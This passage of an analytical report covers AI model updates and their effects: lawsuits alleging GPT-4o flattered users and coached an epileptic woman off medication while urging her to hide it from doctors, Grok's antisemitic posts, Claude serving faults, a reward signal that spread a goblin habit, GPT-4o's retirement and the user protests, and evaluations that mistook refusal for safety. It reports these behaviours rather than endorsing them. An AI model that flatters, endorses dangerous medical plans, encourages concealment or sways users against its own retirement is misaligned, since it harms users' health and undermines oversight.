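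After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This acknowledgment does not establish whether such a failure caused Adam Raine's death.

The lawsuits concern GPT-4o in general, not just the update that OpenAI withdrew. Adam Raine began to discuss suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, weeks before OpenAI released HH, so HH cannot be the reason those conversations began.

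Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into about a week to release GPT-4o in May 2024 ahead of a competing announcement by Google. OpenAI has denied cutting corners on safety but conceded that the launch was stressful for its staff. Even if a court accepts the allegation, the plaintiffs will have to connect the shortened testing to conversations many months later. Adam Raine's conversations about suicide, for example, began about ten months after the launch, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o repeatedly by then. Hurried tests in 2024 could have missed a fault that every later version inherited, but the flattery may equally have come from the later updates, as it did with HH.

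On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the California cases coordinated, so that one proceeding handles their common legal questions and exchange of evidence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, a partisan document, which breaks down eight of the cases. Five of the eight are wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48.

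The proceeding was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, filed another suit on 27 October. They allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her off her seizure medication in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) reported that, by The New York Times'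 count, she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said its newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died. GPT-4o was no longer the default by January, so this case concerns an old model that OpenAI had kept available rather than one it had just switched people to.

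According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, Wan's parents also compare OpenAI's rules on medical advice with its rules on copyright. The Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. This shows that OpenAI can write firm rules, but not that a firm rule against medication advice would be good for users in general, since many people have ordinary questions about their prescriptions.

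No court had ruled on the Wan allegations when City News Service reported them. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a separate suit, but letting a case continue is not a finding that its claims are true. If the parties exchange test results and internal messages and some of these become public before a verdict, outsiders could check the claim about one week of testing and the disputed accounts of what Model Behavior warned of.

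### Grok in July 2025

An assistant can also go wrong while its model stays the same. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages that praised Hitler.

xAI traced the behaviour to a code update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that the update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended the chatbot. The company then deleted the old code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

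Musk gave other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). These explanations can all be true, since bad instructions may have brought out a tendency that the model already had. In that case, xAI removed the instructions but left the tendency in place. The company could test this by giving the old instructions to a different model and comparing the results.

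Grok's replies on X are public, so anyone could see the failure as it happened. In private chats, each user would have seen only their own conversation, and 16 hours might not have been enough for anyone to recognise a pattern.

### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic has published two reports on periods when Claude's answers got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026 and deals mainly with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Each describes three faults, none of which came from retraining a model.

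| Fault | Time until the fix | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025 (30 days) | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Corrected the routing |
| Corrupted text | 25 August to 2 September 2025 (8 days) | A wrong server setting made very unlikely words probable | Withdrew the change |
| Missing words | Late August to 4 September 2025, or 12 September for one model | New code exposed a hidden bug that could drop the most probable next word | Withdrew the code and adopted a more exact method |
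| Less reasoning | 4 March to 7 April 2026 (34 days) | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make replies faster | Restored the higher setting |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 (15 days) | A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning again and again | Corrected the code |
| Clipped answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 (4 days) | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | Removed the line |

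Users' complaints prompted both investigations. In 2025 the complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Some symptoms were hard to miss, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, but others looked like normal variation in answer quality.

The routing fault shows how misleading a small percentage can be. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work among its servers, and two days later the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a user whose first request went to the wrong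 one was likely to get a series of poor answers, while others noticed nothing. On Google's cloud service the fault affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests, so a tester there would almost certainly have missed it.

Anthropic's own tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give the right final answer. Privacy rules also slowed the search. They limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported, so engineers often could not examine the exchanges that went wrong. Looser rules would probably have shortened the search, but they would also have weakened privacy for people who confide in an assistant.

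In 2026 Anthropic again had trouble seeing the problems its customers saw. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments happened to hide the bug that deleted reasoning. InfoQ (2026) described an audit from the same period by an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's report does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match closely. Her analysis relied on detailed session records, which most people who chat with an assistant do not keep.

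The change to reasoning effort was deliberate, and Anthropic announced it inside the product. When users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, the company added notices and an easier way to choose a higher setting. Most people stayed on the new default anyway. These users were mainly programmers, who are more likely than the average ChatGPT user to look for a setting. An opt-out is therefore likely to protect an even smaller share of users in a mass-market assistant.

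The limit on length passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage later, when it removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. OpenAI's update to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 also made answers shorter, and scores for health and mental health fell. The two cases may have different causes, since OpenAI retrained its model and Anthropic only edited a prompt, but in both, shorter answers came with lower scores on some tests.

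Anthropic reported no physical or psychological harm from any of the six faults. They matter for safety because a test of the model alone would have missed most of them. In a chat assistant, a bug like the one that deleted reasoning could make the assistant lose track of something worrying a user said an hour earlier. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code.

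### A habit that outlived its cause

The faults in Claude ended when Anthropic reversed the changes that caused them, but a habit learned in training can be more persistent. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and they kept doing so through several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how this happened.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. "Goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

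Mentions of the creatures increased after GPT-5.4 launched in March 2026, and OpenAI found an important clue in Nerdy, one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI had promised such a choice after the sycophancy incident. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, which made those mentions about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

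OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward signal for playful, nerdy language. Its researchers compared responses to the same tasks and found that in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the signal gave higher scores to responses that mentioned the creatures, which nobody had intended. Mentions of the creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy personality, although the signal applied only to that personality.

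OpenAI described a feedback loop. The reward made the words more common in the model's output, and OpenAI reused some of that output as training examples. Training on those examples made the model even more likely to use the words. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its programming product, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid the subject.

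People outside OpenAI found that instruction and joked about it before the company explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. An outside tester who tried to reproduce the habit reported in *Goblin Mode 24 Hours Later* that about an hour of simple one-message chats produced no goblins. A habit that is obvious across millions of conversations can fail to appear in a small test.

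Flattery could spread in the same way as the harmless goblin metaphors. A reward meant for one optional personality could make the default model more flattering, and its successor could learn the habit from that model's output. OpenAI noticed the goblins partly because the word is odd and easy to count, whereas excessive agreement has no single word to search for.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual change. If every release flatters users 20 per cent more often than the last, the individual increases may not look alarming, but after five releases flattery is about two and a half times as common. HH was bad enough to stand out against GG, but a slightly milder HH might have passed as normal because GG was already too flattering. A provider can guard against this by also testing each new model against a fixed older version.

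### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

Incident reports are good evidence of how things go wrong. Outsiders could hardly have worked out from conversations alone that a thumbs-up signal had weakened another reward, or that an old workaround had been hiding a bug. But most of these explanations come from the company that made the mistake, and other accounts have complicated two of them. Reporters found that GPT-4o's flattery went back further than one update, and Musk blamed a different part of Grok than xAI did.

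The reports are much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen, because they cover only failures that were noticed. Users noticed most of the ones described here, though OpenAI's automated monitors caught the fault in o4-mini. People are less likely to notice that a response left out a crisis line, or that an assistant has become slightly more willing to agree that life is hopeless, than to notice gross flattery, praise of Hitler or stray Thai characters. Users who feel hopeless may also be the least likely to file a complaint.

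Counts of known victims don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, but this covers only cases that reporters could find. OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't measure harm from ChatGPT either, because it includes people who would have been ill anyway.

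The number of published reports also does not show which company is safer. If one provider has 20 serious faults in a year and reports two, while another has five and reports four, the safer company will have published twice as many reports.

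## When the old model is taken away

When a provider changes the default, some people lose a model they relied on. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it gave no notice and restored the model for paying users within days. In February 2026 it gave 15 days' notice and withdrew the model as planned.

### The GPT-5 launch of August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and retired eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. The software developer Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, the old models disappeared from its menu, and saved conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still reach the old models through the API.

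OpenAI wanted to simplify a confusing menu of models. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace all the others so that users would not have to pick one for each task. Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry* reported that OpenAI mentioned the removal only in passing during the launch livestream, while an employee showed how GPT-5 could write a eulogy for the old models.

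GPT-5's router also broke down for several hours or more on launch day. Sam Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). The fault makes the first day's complaints hard to interpret. It may explain poor answers to difficult questions, but it is a less likely reason for people to find GPT-5 cold, and it did not cause them to lose the old models.

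Many of the protests were about work. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a user who had cancelled a subscription after losing GPT-4o, which they used for creative ideas, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing. Others wrote about losing a companion. One called GPT-4.5 "my only friend", so people had become attached to models other than GPT-4o.

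OpenAI gave way quickly. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch how many people used it. By 12 August, all paying users could select it from the menu, but free users could not. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* complained that OpenAI had let people get hooked on the model and then put it behind a $20 subscription.

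Altman said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for their work was a mistake. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that failing to keep GPT-4o available for an interim period "was a miss", and that the "level of attachment" had surprised him, according to TechBriefly (2025). Yet Altman wrote that OpenAI had been tracking such attachment closely for about a year. The company therefore knew about the attachment, but it seems to have underestimated how strong it was or how users would react to a sudden withdrawal.

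Paying users got GPT-4o back only in part. In September, OpenAI's safety router began moving sensitive messages to other models even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Willison (2025) reproduced Turley's explanation that the change applied message by message and was temporary. But for people who used GPT-4o as a confidant, the router replaced it in the conversations that mattered most to them, which were also the ones where OpenAI had most reason to worry about GPT-4o.

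### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had improved in personality and creative work, that users could now adjust the assistant's warmth, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention sycophancy or the lawsuits over users' deaths.

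Fifteen days is arguably less than the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. According to OpenAI's help page, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers had longer, and could use GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose).

For everyone else, the API was only a partial substitute. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API model that matched ChatGPT's recent version of GPT-4o. The newest fixed snapshot that developers could still use in August 2026 dated from November 2024. Someone who rebuilt a companion on it would get an older GPT-4o than the one they had been talking to.

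### How many people 0.1 per cent is

OpenAI gave a percentage but no number of people. In the Fortune article *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated the number at about 100,000, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. That assumption is too low, because OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Each of them used ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so the daily average was at least 900 million divided by seven, or about 129 million.

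On that basis, at least 129,000 people a day chose GPT-4o. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of its weekly users, the figure was about 900,000. The weekly total would be higher still, because some people used the model only on certain days. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* was therefore right to question whether the decision affected only a handful of outliers.

The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it. Only paying users could select GPT-4o. OpenAI had roughly 59 million of them, counting consumers and business users, and between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent of them chose it on a given day. This is still a small minority, but up to 15 times the share OpenAI reported.

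### What the protesters wrote

Most of the research on these two withdrawals examines posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026) studied the first wave of these posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. She collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, dated 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read and labelled all of them. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. About 13 per cent expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning the user relied on the model as a tool, and 6 per cent expressed both.

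Her detailed counts suggest that work played a smaller part than the 13 per cent implies. The label for productivity and automation applied to 55 posts, or 3.7 per cent. Most of the 192 posts in the instrumental group must therefore have qualified under another label, probably the one for feeling respected and understood, which is closer to attachment than to using a tool.

Lai also asked why private disappointment became a public campaign. She searched the posts for words about losing choice and for demands about users' rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent made such demands, compared with 14.9 per cent of the others. The share was 51.6 per cent in posts with strong words such as "forced". Expressions of grief or betrayal did not increase in the same way. Lai concludes that taking away people's choice helped turn their complaints into a protest about rights.

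This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 51.6 per cent comes from 16 posts out of 31, and Lai calls it suggestive. Ten accounts wrote 28 per cent of all the posts, so a few people could have produced much of the pattern. Also, someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change on them is already using the language of rights, whatever first upset them.

Wu followed the movement for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu defined the categories, and GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into them. About 40 per cent of the posts with enough text to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. The table shows how common each reason was among these posts. One post could count under two reasons.

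| Reason given | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o's manner and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

Wu also counted what people asked for. In 46 per cent of posts containing a demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about 21 per cent, they opposed changes to how the model behaved, including the routing of messages to other models. They asked for compensation or another remedy for their losses in only 1 per cent. Wu concludes that the movement was about more than a preference for an old model.

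These figures are provisional. Wu has checked the coding of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, where a human researcher and five language models agreed moderately well, but has not yet checked the coding of demands this way. People may also have written about rights because they expected that argument to persuade OpenAI, or because it was less embarrassing than admitting to loneliness.

Reactions outside the #keep4o hashtag include more complaints about quality. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examined Reddit posts around several ChatGPT model releases. One complaint was that GPT-5 had twice invented things in a single session and pretended to have read a user's story. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared reactions in Japanese and English. A Japanese user wrote of crying all morning, while an English-speaking user found GPT-5 better on some tasks but behind its competitors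 on others. A study limited to #keep4o is likely to miss people who simply thought the new model worked badly.

### Earlier losses of AI companions

People had grieved for chatbots before GPT-4o. Lai summarises a 2024 study by Jaime Banks of the closure of Soulmate, an AI companion app. Users described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death. How they coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Some believed its personality could move and tried to recreate it on another service. Others thought it existed only in that app, so for them the closure was final.

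Replika, another companion app, stayed open but removed erotic role play in 2023. Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues (2024) found that users experienced this as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company, according to Lai's summary. Users still had their accounts, and their companions kept their names but behaved differently. GPT-4o's users were in a similar position, because ChatGPT kept working but a different model answered. One student complained to Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

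Wu cites a study by Skjuve and colleagues (2022) that followed 25 users over 12 weeks and found that their relationships with chatbots generally developed gradually. GPT-4o was the default for 451 days, which gave people much longer to become attached. A provider that replaces its default every two or three months may give users less time to become attached to any one model, though they may become attached to ChatGPT as a whole instead.

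Companion apps are an imperfect guide to ChatGPT because people install them to have a relationship, while most people open ChatGPT for help with a task. The Soulmate and Replika studies show how losing a companion can feel, but we can't use them to estimate how many ChatGPT users would feel that way.

### What self-selected posts cannot show

People who post under #keep4o cared enough to join a campaign, and users who were relieved to leave GPT-4o had little reason to use the hashtag. Even if all 6,270 accounts in Wu's study belonged to people who chose GPT-4o daily in early 2026, they would make up less than 5 per cent of that group on the lowest estimate above. The share of posts that express grief is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of users who grieved.

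The posts also don't show how badly people were hurt. "I can't stop crying" may describe one evening or the start of a long depression, and people often exaggerate when they write for an audience. To measure harm, researchers would need to know how the same people were doing before the withdrawal and some months after it, and compare them with a group that kept the model. Posts could at best show whether an account stopped mentioning GPT-4o, and its owner might have either recovered or given up.

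Some of the people most affected may not have posted. A person who is severely depressed may withdraw from social media, and someone who regards a chatbot as a spouse may not want colleagues to know. So even if the campaign exaggerated the typical reaction, it could still have missed the worst cases.

### The case for withdrawal

GPT-4o had known faults that could hurt people. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and several lawsuits now blame it for users' deaths. A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called the model "insufficiently aligned", according to Wu.

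Victim counts are weaker evidence against GPT-4o than they appear. The Decoder reported that the Human Line Project, a group that supports victims, had compiled roughly 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular assistant for well over a year, so most cases would probably involve it even if every model were equally dangerous. A fair comparison would need each model's cases per million users.

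In August 2025 it was also unclear how much safer the replacement was. OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, but the August version of GPT-5 Instant did badly on OpenAI's hard mental health cases, and OpenAI did not release the improved version until October. By February 2026, users who lost GPT-4o were moving to models that OpenAI had trained to handle distress better, so the safety case for retiring it was stronger than in August.

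A model with few users can still deserve attention from a safety team. Once GPT-4o was no longer the default, only people who deliberately selected it used it, and they probably included many of those who were most attached. To use invented figures, if 1 per cent of GPT-4o's users were vulnerable when everyone had it and 10 per cent of those who remained were vulnerable, the average remaining user would be ten times as likely to need protection.

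Retiring the model does not stop everyone from using it, however. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were trying to build their own version through the API, though it is not known how many succeeded. Outside ChatGPT, they would lose OpenAI's safety router and its system for recognising teenagers. If the most attached users are also the most willing to do this work, retiring the model could leave some of them less protected than before.

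Cost is another reason to retire old models. Altman gave it as the reason for limiting GPT-4.5 to the Pro plan in August 2025. For GPT-4o, OpenAI said only that retirement would help it focus on the models most people used, and did not estimate the savings. The company also kept a version of GPT-4o running for developers, so it did not save the full cost of maintaining the model.

### The case for continued access

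Suddenly losing a model can itself hurt people. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, said that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but that losing this help without warning could be painful for someone who already relied on it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy users might be fine, while others could grieve as they would for a friend. The posts and the studies of companion apps support her view that some users grieve this way, but they do not measure how often it leads to lasting harm.

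This argument supports withdrawing a model carefully better than it supports keeping it available permanently. No company can promise to run a model forever, and if attachment grows with use, a later withdrawal may hurt more. Daring Fireball similarly argued that paying customers could reasonably expect notice, but not indefinite access to old models.

Supporters of GPT-4o also argue that adults should be free to choose. Adults are allowed to drink and gamble, though both can do serious harm, and many people used GPT-4o for low-risk purposes such as writing fiction. Johnson thought some isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practising their social skills with a friendly chatbot. A provider that removes a model because a minority of users came to harm takes those benefits away from everyone else.

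The argument from choice is weaker if the model influences the choice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A user who wants to keep a flattering model may want it partly because it flatters. But a company could use the same reasoning to dismiss any satisfied customer. In Wu's study, about 13 per cent of the posts containing a demand objected to descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted, deluded or fake. Researchers could test the warning by asking former users again after several months on a newer model. If most no longer wanted GPT-4o back, their earlier enthusiasm may have depended on continued contact with it, or they may have got used to the change.

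Removing a model also disrupts the work that people have built on it. Lai quotes a post by a creative professional who called the loss of GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". Users learn how to phrase requests for a particular model, and those methods may not work on its successor. This harm is easier to reduce, because a professional with enough notice can test the new model and rewrite instructions before the old one is removed. GPT-4o was never stable to build on anyway, since OpenAI had repeatedly changed it under the same name.

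For such users, a fixed snapshot would be more useful than the GPT-4o entry in ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the later GPT-4o's improvements to a dated model, but it did not issue a snapshot of that version. In Wu's study, 3.5 per cent of the posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently.

### Whether a slower withdrawal helps

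Withdrawing a model gradually is a sensible precaution, and the obvious compromise if both sides have a point, but the evidence that it reduces distress is weak. Lai cites research on other software, where optional updates with clear settings helped people adapt because they felt more in control. That research did not cover people who had lost a companion.

OpenAI's two withdrawals do not settle whether advance notice helps users. Protest on X peaked around the February retirement, when users had two weeks' notice, rather than in August, when they had none. This does not show that notice made things worse, because by February the campaign was larger and better organised, the notice gave its members time to act, and OpenAI, unlike in August, did not back down. The number of posts also measures protest rather than suffering, so users could have coped better in February and still posted more.

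The six months between the withdrawals were in effect a gradual retirement. Paying users could keep GPT-4o while they tried newer models, and by January few still chose it each day. This suggests many people will move on without being forced, although the safety router may have driven some away from GPT-4o by interrupting conversations they valued. The decline in use does not show that the delay helped those who stayed.

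The router also shows that a partial withdrawal can anger people. Sending only sensitive messages to a safer model should protect users while leaving them GPT-4o for everything else, but an attached user may be upset when a different personality answers in the middle of a painful conversation. At the time, ChatGPT named the active model only if the user asked. OpenAI could have reduced the surprise by telling users at that moment that another model was answering and why.

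A provider such as OpenAI could test gradual withdrawal the next time it retires a model. It could randomly assign willing users either to lose the model on the planned date or to have their use of it limited a little more each week over the following two months. It could then survey both groups before the change and three months afterwards about their mood, sleep and contact with other people. Users who seemed at risk would need human support whichever group they were in. But if the model had a serious known fault, keeping it for another two months could do more harm than the slower withdrawal prevented.

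### The users missing from the studies

Free users had the least warning and the fewest options. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, only people on paid plans could choose between models. Free users therefore no longer had access to GPT-4o by February 2026, so its withdrawal then, which drew the largest wave of protest, did not directly affect them.

Free users were probably a large majority of the people attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of possibly heightened attachment, which would be 1.35 million people at 900 million weekly users. More than nine in ten users had no paid plan in February 2026. Attached users may be more likely than others to subscribe, but even if a third of them did, 900,000 would still be free users.

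Free users are hard to find in the research. Lai and Wu did not record which plan each poster used, so they could not compare free users with subscribers. People who know the names of models are also more likely to use the hashtag #keep4o. A free user might notice only that ChatGPT had suddenly become colder, and would have no reason to search for the hashtag. Subscribers also had a better chance of being heard because they could threaten to cancel, while an unhappy free user could leave without anyone asking why.

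OpenAI could use its existing records to study free users. GPT-5 reached accounts gradually, so for a short time some free users had lost GPT-4o while others still had it. If the order was close to random, the company could compare the two groups for signs of distress, longer conversations or a sudden end to daily use. It could then follow the heaviest GPT-4o users for several months after the switch to see whether those signs faded.

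## What outside researchers have measured

Researchers outside OpenAI give the same prompts to the old and new models and compare the responses. This shows how the new model behaves, while posts about a lost model show how people felt about the switch. The researchers choose their own prompts and graders, so their results do not depend on OpenAI's choices. But they often cannot tell exactly which model and safeguards they are testing.

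### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In mid-2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm it. They used the API to compare GPT-4 snapshots from March and June of that year. The final version of their paper covers eight tasks:

| Task | What the score counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
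| Is this number prime? | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a puzzle about digits | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive or dangerous questions | Questions answered | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion surveys | Questions answered | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Questions that need several facts | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Writing code | Code that runs as delivered and passes tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
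| US medical exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact matches | 24.6% | 27.2% |

Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* led with a result on prime numbers. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 primes in March but only 2.4 per cent in June.

That test had a serious flaw, because all 500 numbers were prime and "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. They found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". The final version of the study includes 500 composites as well, and its breakdown of the answers gives these scores:

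| Numbers in the test | March | June | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 points |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |

Accuracy either falls sharply or improves greatly between the same two snapshots, depending on which numbers are in the test. A program that always answered "composite" would score 0 per cent on primes, 100 per cent on composites and 50 per cent on an equal mix, almost the same as the June snapshot.

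The March snapshot's 84 per cent isn't good evidence that it was doing arithmetic either. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about 67 per cent of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those numbers composite and all the rest prime would also score about 84 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded such easy cases by using only composites with no factor below 30. They also noticed that the March snapshot would list the divisors it needed to check and then give a result without checking them.

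One real change was in how GPT-4 followed instructions. When asked to think step by step, the March snapshot wrote 638 characters on average and the June snapshot wrote about four. Without that instruction, their scores were much closer, at 59.6 and 51.0 per cent. The code result may also reflect formatting rather than lost skill, because the June snapshot more often put extra text around its code, which stopped the output from running as delivered. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had not checked whether the code was correct. The final version added tests but still required the output to run exactly as delivered, so extra text could make correct code fail.

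Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that people had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A model acquires most of its capabilities in its long initial training, while later and cheaper fine-tuning affects which ones it displays. Safety still depends on behaviour, because a model that can recognise a suicidal message but usually doesn't will usually fail to help the person who wrote it.

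Their criticism of the test applies to safety research too. If every prompt in a safety test is dangerous, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, just as a model that always said "prime" would have passed the first version of the arithmetic test. GPT-4 answered 21 of Chen and colleagues' 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June, but without similar harmless questions we can't tell whether it had become more careful or just more reluctant to answer.

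### GPT-5 and GPT-4o on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harms, reported that GPT-5 was more dangerous than GPT-4o. It sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Landymore reported in Futurism that 63 of GPT-5's responses were harmful (53 per cent), against 52 of GPT-4o's (43 per cent). GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note to the user's parents, for example, which GPT-4o refused to do.

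A difference of 11 responses is weak evidence by itself. If the two models were equally harmful and the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time.

OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested the API rather than the ChatGPT app, which has further safeguards, and that the results did not reflect improvements OpenAI made in October. These points matter for estimating how many users saw such responses, but they don't explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, if CCDH tested both models through the API. ChatGPT users also had the August version of GPT-5 for about two months before the October update.

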